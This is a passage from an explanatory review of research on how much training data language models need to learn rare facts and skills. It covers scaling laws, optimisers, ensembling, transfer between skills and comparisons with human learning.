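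A model that perfectly matched the distribution of text would make no such errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. A model can also avoid them by answering "I don't know", so later training can reduce the number of false statements a good deal without teaching the model any of the missing facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this answer because most tests give it no more credit than a wrong one.

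### Obscure facts in recent models

Modern models know far more than BLOOM did. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of Pine AI describes asking successive models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from a single year. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from several years.

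Li also tested 201 models on 1,311 questions at seven levels of obscurity, choosing facts that a model could not work out from other knowledge. Some questions asked when a museum or university was founded. Others asked for a computer scientist's specialism and one verifiable piece of work, such as the title of a paper. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer the questions about researchers whose work had been cited only 10 to 50 times.

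Among 93 open models whose size is public, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, much as Kandpal and colleagues had found four years earlier. Newer models were hardly better than older ones of the same size. Li estimates the improvement at about 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier study of general ability found that the number of parameters needed to reach a given standard halved every three and a half months. Li calculates that if recall had improved at that rate, accuracy would have risen ten times faster than the estimate.

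This suggests that years of better training methods have done little to help models of a given size learn obscure facts. Either the models still need about as many exposures as before, or they have no spare capacity and would have to lose one fact to store another. Li favours the second explanation, but the test can't show which is right.

Li removed test questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filters out ambiguous questions, but it also guarantees part of the trend with model size. Some commercial models also refuse to answer questions they could answer, which Li estimates can lower a score by tens of percentage points.

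### Whether the counts carry over to skills

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies only to what they call arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the 1977 publication of Stephen King's novel *The Shining* as an example. No rule connects the title to the year, so a model has to see the fact in training to learn it. Systematic facts, by contrast, follow from rules, so a model that has learned to add can give the sum of two numbers that have never appeared together in any text.

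Skills are easier to learn than facts in one respect, because many different examples can teach the same skill. Every sum in the training data is practice at addition, but only a sentence about *The Shining* can teach a model when the book came out. Learning a skill therefore depends on how often the whole skill appears in the data, which may be far more often than any one problem does.

A skill can also be harder to learn than a fact because its examples don't state what the model has to learn. In the test that Michaud and colleagues built, each task depended on three positions out of 100. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions, so identifying the right three takes about 17 bits, almost the same as a birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. A sentence about someone's birth gives the whole date at once, but an example of the task gives only the answer "odd" or "even", which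 is at most one bit. Even an ideal learner would therefore need around 17 examples to find the positions, and a network that has to find them by gradual adjustment would probably need many more.

Few studies have measured this directly for skills. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document that mentioned "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. They drew new coordinates for each example, and with about 99 million possible questions, a small model could not store all the answers. As with the biographies, the model learned almost nothing until the share of mathematical text passed a threshold, and then improved quickly. At least one simple skill therefore has a threshold, as facts do. But finding a slope takes only a few steps of arithmetic, and nobody knows whether the same holds for an ability such as writing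 a good proof.

In the experiment with the invented passages, Chang, Park and colleagues tested whether OLMo could repeat a sentence, recognise it in other words, and combine information from several sentences. OLMo gained least at combining information, but in most cases it also forgot this more slowly. If skills are more like combining information than like recall, a model may need more exposures to learn them and may then keep them for longer.

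The counts for facts are therefore a poor guide to how many examples a particular skill needs, but they do make it hard to defend a single value of k for all purposes. In these experiments, 100 exposures were enough for some facts in favourable conditions, while 3,000 were not enough for others in a small model trained mostly on text about something else.

### Facts that a model can look up

For many facts, the number of exposures hardly matters because the model can consult a document when answering. Kandpal and colleagues gave models from the GPT-Neo family the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer to each question. Accuracy rose dramatically, especially for rare facts, and became highest for the facts that appeared in the fewest training documents. In a more realistic test, a standard search method chose three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. This also improved accuracy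 at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts, though the search was slightly less successful for them.

With a search tool, a single document can replace a thousand exposures in training. The tool has to be able to find a document containing the fact, and the model has to search when it needs to and be able to use what it finds. For example, a model that can already subtract and divide can look up the formula for a slope in the middle of a task and apply it. But a textbook on étale cohomology is of little use to a model that can't follow the arguments, and abilities of that kind still depend on the number of training examples.

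## Whether larger models and better training methods need fewer examples

Larger models and better training methods can both reduce the number of exposures a model needs to learn a skill. Their effect on rare skills is harder to determine because most measurements are of average loss.

### Why a small model leaves out a rare task

In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, a larger network has the capacity for more skills. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines how training uses that capacity and why a small network may never learn a rare task, however long it trains.

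They begin with a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task depends on several independent features of the input, some more important than others. The network reduces the input to a short list of numbers, and a separate output stage for each task works from that list. The length of the list is the network's width. A network of width w has room for w features, and it achieves the lowest average loss by keeping the w features with the highest utility:

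utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

The strength of a feature is the amount by which the loss on its task falls when the network keeps it.

Suppose a common task makes up 94% of the data and has four features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. A rare task makes up the other 6% and has one feature, with strength 1.

| Feature | Utility | Narrowest network that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
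| Common task, first | 0.94 | Width 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.235 | Width 2 |
| Common task, third | 0.104 | Width 3 |
| Rare task, only feature | 0.06 | Width 4 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.059 | Width 5 |

A network of width 3 fails completely at the rare task, although even a network of width 1 could learn it if trained on nothing else. As in Gu and colleagues' theory, more data from the same mixture doesn't help. A developer could instead widen the network to 4, or keep the width at 3 and raise the rare task's share of the data from 6% to just over 10%.

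If the common task in the example has a long series of features whose strengths keep falling as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a task with frequency p needs a width of about 1/√p. A task a hundred times rarer then needs a network ten times wider. In a large language model, that means roughly a hundred times as many parameters, so the number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the task's rarity. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the predicted relationship depends on how quickly the strengths fall.

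Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on 32 such tasks, and the networks kept features in very nearly the predicted order. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help the networks that were too narrow. When the tasks also varied in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order. A strong feature of a rare task could come before a weak feature of a more common one.

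### How common tasks erase what a model learned from rare ones

The theory of utility describes where training ends up. Huang and colleagues also explain how it gets there, through interference. Their simplest example is a network with a single unit, which can serve a common task, a rare task or a compromise between them. An example of the rare task moves the unit slightly towards that task, and each example of the common task moves it back. After G common examples in a row, the share of the movement that remains is about

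e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of each training step. If η is 0.001, about 14% remains after 1,000 common examples and 0.005% after 5,000. By the time the next rare example arrives, the unit has to start again almost from the beginning.

A wider network escapes this cycle because it soon learns nearly everything the common tasks require, and those tasks change it only through the errors it still makes on them. Huang and colleagues prove that updates from common tasks have a size of at most 2√(ur), where u is the highest utility of any common feature and r is the total utility of the common features the network has not yet learned. Reducing r to a hundredth therefore reduces this maximum to a tenth. Once these updates are small, what the network learns from rare examples can build up, even when the examples are far apart.

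To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then put enough rare examples into one batch to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks improved after each of these batches but lost the improvement before the next one, while wide networks retained enough of it to keep improving. Longer gaps reduced learning at every width, but much more in narrow networks.

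### The same effects in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with OLMo's design, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of two invented tasks that use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99. An example of the comparison task is two of these tokens followed by a third that means "true" or "false", depending on whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose number matches the last two digits of the sum.

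Each task has 10,000 possible pairs of tokens. The models trained on half of the pairs and were tested on the other half, so a model that had only memorised its examples would fail. Task frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, a task appeared once every ten batches, or about 5,000 times in the longest runs.

Larger models learned rarer tasks, but the effect of size depended on how often the task appeared. When the comparison task had a frequency between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, size affected only the speed of learning. Models of every size had roughly the same loss on the task once they reached the same loss on ordinary text, and the larger models reached that loss with less data. When the task appeared only once per batch, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models stopped improving on it one after another while the larger ones continued. A full run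 at that frequency contains about 50,000 examples, ten for each pair in the training half, so the smaller models did not stop for lack of examples.

The spacing of examples mattered here too. Some models saw one example of the comparison task in every batch, others saw ten every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. All received the same total, but those with the longest gaps did worse. The clustering of rare topics in real text may therefore slow learning, as well as making some topics more likely to be missing.

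The researchers also measured interference directly. They identified the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured how closely updates from unrelated text lined up with the direction that would change the model's performance on the task. On this scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09 from batch to batch, and below 0.0001 in the billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. Unrelated text therefore interfered with the task neurons much more in the small model than in the large one.

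Huang and colleagues do not claim that interference fully explains the benefits of size. Larger models can also represent more complex solutions and may use each example better. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters, or models trained on far more text than is usual for their size. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, and they say that much rarer tasks might behave differently. Their lowest frequency is still 24,000 times higher than one in 10¹². They also suggest that making a task more common in the data may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger, which is Millidge's argument for targeted data.

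### How far size can replace data

The scaling law gives a more general answer for the average loss, though not for any particular skill. Its two reducible terms are A/N^α for the limited size of the model and B/D^β for the limited data. The limit on what size can do follows in four steps:

1. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. Researchers call a model trained with this balance compute-optimal.
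2. At that point, the size term is β/α times the data term, so the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. With infinitely many parameters, the size term disappears. The data term can then be (1 + β/α) times larger without raising the loss.
4. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives α as 0.34 and β as 0.28, which makes the factor about 8.5. Even a model of unlimited size would therefore need nearly an eighth of the data to reach the same loss.

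These exponents are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the original training runs from a coloured chart and refitted the formula, obtaining 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. The original researchers had stopped their fitting procedure too early and rounded β down from 0.2849. The rounding alone makes the predicted data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. For a model like Chinchilla, which the original researchers built to test their findings, the original fit gives about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new fit gives about 20, the ratio the researchers used.

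| Increase in model size | Reduction in data, original exponents | Reduction in data, refitted exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Most of the possible reduction in examples comes from the first hundredfold increase in model size. Huang and colleagues quote yet another pair of exponents, 0.46 and 0.51, which would put the limit at 4.3. But these appear to describe how model size and data should grow with computing power, since the original paper gives the same two numbers for that relationship.

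*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the original fit's advice on dividing computing power between model size and data holds up well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the starting values for the fitting procedure were "entirely heuristic". But the limit is below ten with any of these exponents, so the dispute over them makes little difference here.

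The size of the starting model makes a much larger difference. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want a model to be cheap to run may train it on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the usual recommendation. By the same formula, a model of unlimited size could match such a model with about 140 times less data. Most of that saving comes from replacing a starting model that was unusually small for its data.

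By the same calculation, a small model with unlimited data can match a compute-optimal model up to about ten times its size, but no larger. Huang and colleagues also conclude that no amount of data removes all of a large model's advantage, but they assume that loss falls faster with size when data is unlimited. In the scaling law, unlimited data changes only the constant, not the exponent. Their conclusion still follows if the scaling law holds far beyond the range in which researchers have tested it.

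If a skill takes 10¹⁵ tokens to learn, an 8.5-fold saving would reduce that to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴, which is less than the estimated stock of high-quality human text but four times a training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens. The limit of 8.5 could be too low or too high for a rare skill, because the formula compares models with the same average loss, and such models can differ in their rare skills. In the OLMo experiment, larger models did better at the rarest comparison tasks than smaller ones with the same loss on ordinary text. If a small model can't learn a task from any amount of data, the benefit of size can't be expressed as a finite factor.

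### Why the optimiser matters for rare words

Training calculates how much a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, which is called the slope, then changes all the parameters slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns these slopes into changes. In gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, each change is proportional to the slope. Because the loss is an average over the whole text, a rare word contributes very little to the slope.

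Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a simplified problem in which each word has its own parameter. After t steps, the share of the original error that remains for a word with frequency p is

(1 − ηp)^t

where η is again the step size. Training becomes unstable if η is much above 1 divided by the frequency of the most common word. If that word makes up 5% of the text, η can be about 20. The error on the most common word then disappears in one step, while a word that appears once in a million needs about 35,000 steps to halve its error. A word a hundred times rarer needs 3.5 million steps. The longest OLMo runs in Huang and colleagues' experiment had only about 50,000.

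Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely avoids this by dividing each parameter's change by the typical size of its recent slopes. If a parameter affects only one rare word, the word's frequency appears in both the slope and the divisor, so it cancels out and the parameter changes about as quickly as one for a common word.

Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with gradient descent and with Adam, and sorted the words into ten groups by frequency, each making up about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group. Slow progress on rare words also slows the fall in average loss.

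They then reproduced the effect with images instead of text. They doubled the size of a collection of handwritten digits, which had about 5,000 images of each digit, by adding about 10,000 categories with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the added half, but Adam improved on both halves. The researchers calculated every update from the whole collection, so no category was missing from a batch, and the slow learning therefore came from the optimiser. They do not claim that rare categories are the only reason Adam works better.

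Adam's correction works less well when common and rare items share parameters, because the common items then largely determine both the direction of the update and the divisor. A newer optimiser, Muon, separates the update to a whole matrix of parameters into independent patterns and gives them all the same strength. Frequent facts tend to produce strong patterns, so equalising them gives rare facts more influence.

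*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. A model with 160 million parameters was trained to answer questions about them. It soon answered almost perfectly about the most common people, whether it was trained with gradient descent, Adam or Muon. Muon did substantially better than Adam on the rare people, and its results varied less between runs. Most of the benefit came from using Muon on the parts of the model that are thought to store facts. Using it only on the parts that determine which earlier words the model attends to made little difference.

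Wang and colleagues also prove a result about a much simpler memory with two groups of facts, one common and one rare. With Muon, by the time the memory has learned its best-known fact, it has learned the worst-known one almost equally well. Gradient descent leaves a large gap between the two when the memory holds many facts. With Adam, learning can be as even as with Muon or much less even, depending on how the memory represents the facts. The proof assumes that every update reflects all the facts in proportion to their frequency. In real training, most batches contain nothing about a given rare fact, so no optimiser can learn it from them.

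These studies show that the number of exposures a rare item needs depends partly on the optimiser. How far the improvement extends to skills is less clear. Kunstner and colleagues sort examples by the word the model has to predict. But a rare skill may use mostly common words, as a mathematical proof does, so balancing the words would not necessarily balance the skills.

### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

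Most training methods date from a time when computing power was scarcer than text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. They therefore asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Their main experiments used just 200 million tokens of web text.

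Training a large model on the same text several times helped at first, but with too many repetitions or parameters the model began to fit the peculiarities of that text, and its loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The scaling law assumes fresh text and doesn't include this effect, so a developer who only enlarged a model would not get the savings in the table above.

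Kim and colleagues fixed the problem with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising details by shrinking the parameters slightly at every training step. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this setting, loss fell steadily as the models grew. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

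Ensembling worked better than making a single model larger. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the estimated limit for one model of unlimited size, possibly because a single model tends to rely on one of several clues in the text, while separately trained models rely on different ones. The table gives the estimated loss in nats per token and compares the amount of data used with the amount the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

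| Training method | Estimated best loss | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Among the models Kim and colleagues trained, the best single model reduced the data needed by a factor of 2.09, and the best group of five by 3.75. The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest they would continue at larger scales. But the large training set assumed here has 3 × 10¹³ tokens, nearly 20,000 times as many.

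A developer doesn't have to run the whole ensemble after training it. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight models and trained a single new model on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of the improvement.

The largest saving in data came from a test in mathematics. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A group of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three sets of mathematics questions, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection scored 39.2%. They report this as a 17.5-fold saving. But part of the gain came from better training settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated text raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%. The model trained on 73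 billion tokens used standard settings. Better settings might also have raised its score, which would make the true saving smaller.

Repeating the text also raises the number of exposures. Kim and colleagues' best single models went over the text 8 or 16 times, so a skill with 30 examples would get 240 or 480 exposures. These repeats probably teach a skill less well than the same number of different examples would, and they don't help with a skill that has no examples in the text. The study's general tests, mostly of everyday reasoning and school science, don't measure how much the method helps with rare skills.

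### The comparison with people

People seem to learn from far less text than any of these methods require. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. Hsu and Chater's assumption of six million words a year gives about half as many. Patel puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as much text as Patel's estimate for a person, and training on 200 trillion uses a million times as much.

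Patel gives similar examples from physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of experience of the physical world. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to perform complex, open-ended tasks.

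One objection is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to store a trained brain. His figure is probably too high. The genome has about three billion letters, and each needs only two bits, so it takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his reply. He suggests that evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning.

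This reply rules out an inherited store of knowledge, but people could still inherit a short description of a good way to learn, and that could save an enormous amount of data. A learner with fewer possible rules to choose from needs fewer examples, according to the formula for sample complexity. Evolution may therefore explain much of the difference between people and models without having stored any facts. Developers would still have to find a similar way of learning, so the gap is still real.

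Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each further skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, but developers use hundreds of experts to teach a skill to a pretrained model. The difference is smaller for skills a model can pick up from a few examples in its prompt.

Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this information would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would put the ratio roughly between a hundred and ten thousand. He replies that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra information can't be what makes people intelligent. He adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

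The second point is doubtful, since signing is also language and a child in a signing family may see a lot of it. The first shows that no single one of these senses is essential, but a blind person can still hear and touch and a deaf person can still see, so information from the remaining senses could still reduce the amount of language a person needs.

Some researchers expect larger models to close the gap. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, while Patel puts the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse counts as a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. According to the scaling law, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 4.5. Patel points out that even unlimited size would reduce it only by a factor of about ten, in line with the 8.5 derived above. He concludes that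 people are on a different scaling curve.

His conclusion is reasonable for current training methods, but comparing total data exaggerates the difference. A leading model learns dozens of languages and facts about thousands of subjects that no single person knows, and much of its training text goes towards those. It would be fairer to compare how much data each learner needs to reach the same level in the same skill. By Patel's estimates, people still need at least a thousand times less data to learn to drive, though a company needs its cars to be safer than a teenager who has just learned.

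Kim and colleagues' experiments used 200 million tokens, which matches Patel's estimate for a person. Even with unlimited computing power, their best method would leave a loss of about 3.17 nats per token. Their curves suggest that unlimited text would lower it to about 1.9. More text could therefore improve a model with a person's supply of text by about 1.3 nats, or 1.8 bits, per token. This difference doesn't directly measure the gap between models and people, since people may also be poor at predicting the exact next word.

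The limit on gains from size applies only while the training method stays the same. Ensembling has already produced a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model, so better methods can move past that limit. But the savings measured so far, mostly twofold to fivefold for general text, are small compared with the gap between models and people, which is a factor of thousands. Human learning is evidence that far fewer examples can be enough, but it doesn't explain how to build a model that learns that efficiently.

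## Whether rare abilities can be learned from common ones

The estimate that a skill takes k/p tokens assumes that a model learns each skill only from examples of that skill. If practice at common skills also helps with rare ones, a model may need few or no examples of a rare skill.

### A theory of combined skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that models learn to combine skills almost as quickly as they learn the skills themselves. They treat text as a collection of passages, from a paragraph to a few pages long, each of which takes several skills to understand. They borrow an example from computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To tell who "they" are, a reader has to know how pronouns work, what "because" implies, and that demonstrations can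 turn violent.

The theory imagines an examiner who adds multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", to every passage. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that need the skill. Its competence at a combination is its success rate on passages that need all the skills in it. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that the model's errors on the questions closely track the reducible part of its prediction loss. Halving that loss then halves the share of passages it gets wrong.
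2. Suppose also that each passage needs a random selection of skills. Errors on a small share of passages then involve many different skills, so most skills must have a fairly low error rate.
3. Join the passages in pairs. Each pair needs twice as many skills, which one can treat as a random set of two-skill combinations. The share of pairs with an error is at most twice the share of single passages with one.
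4. Once the loss has halved, the share of pairs with an error is therefore no larger than the share of single passages with an error used to be. Whatever step 2 guaranteed for single skills now holds for combinations of two.

Under the scaling law, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 10^0.28, or about two. The larger model can then handle combinations of four skills as well as the smaller one handled combinations of two, and a further tenfold increase in both takes it to eight. Each increase requires about 100 times as much computation.

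Step 2 rests on a counting argument. Let θ be the share of passages the model gets wrong, N the number of passages, and n the number of skills that each one needs. There are about 2^(N × H) ways to choose which passages are wrong, where H = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). Now pick any group containing a share a of the skills. The probability that a given choice of errors hits this group b times as often as chance would suggest is about 2^(−N × nθ × D), where

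D = ab log₂ b + (1 − ab) log₂((1 − ab)/(1 − a))

If nθD is larger than H, then almost certainly at least a share 1 − a of the skills have an error rate of at most bθ, whichever passages the model gets wrong. For example, if a model gets 10% of passages wrong and each passage needs eight skills, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of about 31% or less. This is a worst-case bound, so the real results may be better.

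Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills. If a model trained on 10¹⁰ tokens is good at the individual skills, a suitably larger model trained on 10¹³ tokens should be good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such combinations, so nearly all of them must be missing from the training text.

Much of this conclusion comes from the assumptions. The scaling law describes loss on new text, and the theory assumes that new text is full of combinations of skills the model has never seen. If both are true, a model whose loss keeps falling must be handling new combinations. Arora and Goyal calculate how many, but they don't explain how a network does it. In real text, some skills usually appear together, as algebra and mechanics do in physics textbooks, so a model could lower its loss a good deal by learning a limited number of common combinations. The link between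 loss and understanding is also mostly assumed. Arora and Goyal prove a version of it only for artificial questions about which of two lists contains the next word.

The guarantee is weakest for rare skills. When skills differ in frequency, it covers a share of all the occasions on which text calls for a skill, and few of those occasions involve any given rare skill. In the example with eight skills per passage, the guarantee would still hold if a model failed completely at a set of skills making up 1.3% of these occasions and was perfect at everything else, because only about 10% of passages would need any skill in the set. If frequency falls with the square of a skill's rank, as in an earlier example, the set could include every skill except the 50 or so most common. The theory therefore supports transfer to rare combinations of common skills, but gives little reason to expect a model to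 learn a rare skill that isn't made of common ones. Arora and Goyal noticed that chatbots could write a few lines illustrating a list of language skills, but did worse when the list included harder or less common ones.

### Deleting a construction from the training text

Researchers can test transfer directly by deleting every example of a rare pattern from the training data and checking whether a model still learns it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days". The phrase is odd because English speakers normally say "five beautiful days" and don't use "a" with a plural noun. In a 100-million-word corpus, they found 2,448 examples, in about 0.02% of the utterances.

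They trained small language models on this text with and without the examples, then tested them on 2,027 phrases of the same kind. People had rated these phrases clearly acceptable, and none appeared in the training text. To score a point, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four damaged versions of it. For "a beautiful five days", the damaged versions would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days".

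Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained without any of the 2,448 examples scored 47%. The paper gives 6.25% as the score from guessing, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent. But all four include the correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would score 20%. The models trained without the examples kept 64% of the advantage over guessing if the baseline is 6.25%, and 54% if it is 20%. Simple models that count sequences of two or four words scored zero, so the frequencies of neighbouring words don't explain the result.

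Misra and Mahowald also rewrote the examples in an order that English doesn't allow, such as "five beautiful a days", and trained models on the altered text. These models scored 37% on the order they had seen and 43% on the correct English order, which they hadn't seen. They learned less about the unnatural order from more than two thousand examples than they learned about the natural one from related English phrases.

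To find out which phrases had helped, the researchers also deleted about 63,000 phrases that treat several things as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time". Without these phrases, the models gave unseen examples of the rare construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Evening out how often adjectives and numerals follow "a" also had a large effect. Deleting phrases such as "the usual forty dollars" made almost no difference, although they look more like the rare construction than "a few days" does. It may therefore be hard to predict which common material will help with a rare skill.

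Direct examples still added 23 percentage points, and varied examples helped more than repetitive ones. When Misra and Mahowald kept only half of the examples, models generally learned the construction better from the half with the wider range of adjectives and nouns.

This is good evidence that grammar can transfer, but the test was favourable. The construction appears about once in 41,000 words, far more often than the rarest skills discussed here, and the related constructions that help models learn it are about 26 times more common still. Misra and Mahowald also tested only whether the models could recognise the right form of a phrase, not whether they could use its meaning in a task.

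### A grammar in which common rules don't help

A rare item can benefit from transfer only if it has something in common with more frequent ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* describes an artificial language in which rare items have nothing in common with frequent ones. Each string begins as a single label. Rules replace the label with a pair of hidden symbols, then replace each of these with another pair, and so on until only visible tokens remain. Every symbol has several alternative rules, whose frequencies follow a power law at one level and are equal at all the others.

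A learner can discover the rules because pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol have the same relationship with the label, much as synonyms appear in similar contexts. For a rare rule, the learner has fewer examples from which to detect this relationship. When the power law applies to the bottom level, the number of training strings needed to learn a rule is roughly

v × m^(L−1) / f

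where v is the number of symbols at each level, m the number of rules for each symbol, L the number of levels, and f how often the symbol uses that rule. Suppose there are 25 symbols, 25 rules for each and two levels, with frequencies that fall with the square of the rank. The most common rule then takes about 1,000 strings to learn and the rarest about 630,000. This is the same inverse relationship with frequency as in the models of separate skills. Learning the common rules doesn't reveal the rare ones, because the researchers drew all the rules at random.

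The researchers studied two tasks in this language. In classification, a network receives the whole string and predicts its label. In next-token prediction, it receives every token except the last and predicts the last one. Rare rules take longer to learn in both tasks, but they affect the overall learning curves differently.

In classification, a network that has learned the bottom rules can replace the tokens with hidden symbols and work up through the levels to the label. Its remaining errors come from strings that contain a rare rule it hasn't yet learned. The error therefore falls along the same power law as in Hutter's model of memorisation, and the frequencies of the rules determine how fast. The number of levels affects only how much data the network needs before this decline begins.

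In next-token prediction, the network first learns to use the tokens closest to the missing one. More distant tokens would also help, but their relationship with the missing token is weaker and takes more data to detect. The loss therefore falls in stages as the network learns to use longer stretches of context. In the researchers' experiment with 32 symbols and eight rules for each, each further stage takes about 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter. The loss therefore follows a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of one third, however uneven the frequencies are. They change only the details of the curve and the loss at which it flattens.

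If natural language resembles this grammar, prediction loss falls smoothly because the model learns to use longer contexts, not because of the long tail of skills in the derivation based on Zipf's law. We could then infer nothing about how common the rare skills are from the slope of a scaling law, but each rare rule would still take just as long to learn.

The grammar also fits part of Arora and Goyal's theory, since a network that has learned the rules can handle strings it has never seen. It needs few extra examples to combine those rules in new ways, but each new rule needs its own examples. Real languages are easier to learn because their rules aren't random, as Misra and Mahowald's experiment shows. Nobody knows how many of the rare abilities people care about are like "a beautiful five days", which can be learned from more common phrases, rather than like an arbitrary rule.

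### Common and rare versions of the same task

If transfer worked well, a model that could do a common task could also do a rare variant of equal difficulty. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with pairs of closely related tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts every letter | By three places: 76% | By two places: 2% |
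| Join one letter from each word in a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Disguise an English sentence | Pig Latin, with "-ay": 39% | Invented version, with "-uv": 13% |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three shifts that are most common on the web, but fewer than 3% for each of the other 22. Its accuracy didn't exactly follow frequency, since it did better with shifts of one and three (the shift Julius Caesar used) than with 13, the most common of all.

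GPT-4's accuracy at sorting numbers supports the explanation that frequency matters. McCoy and colleagues found about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order in a large collection of web text. Ascending and descending order had similar counts, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy.

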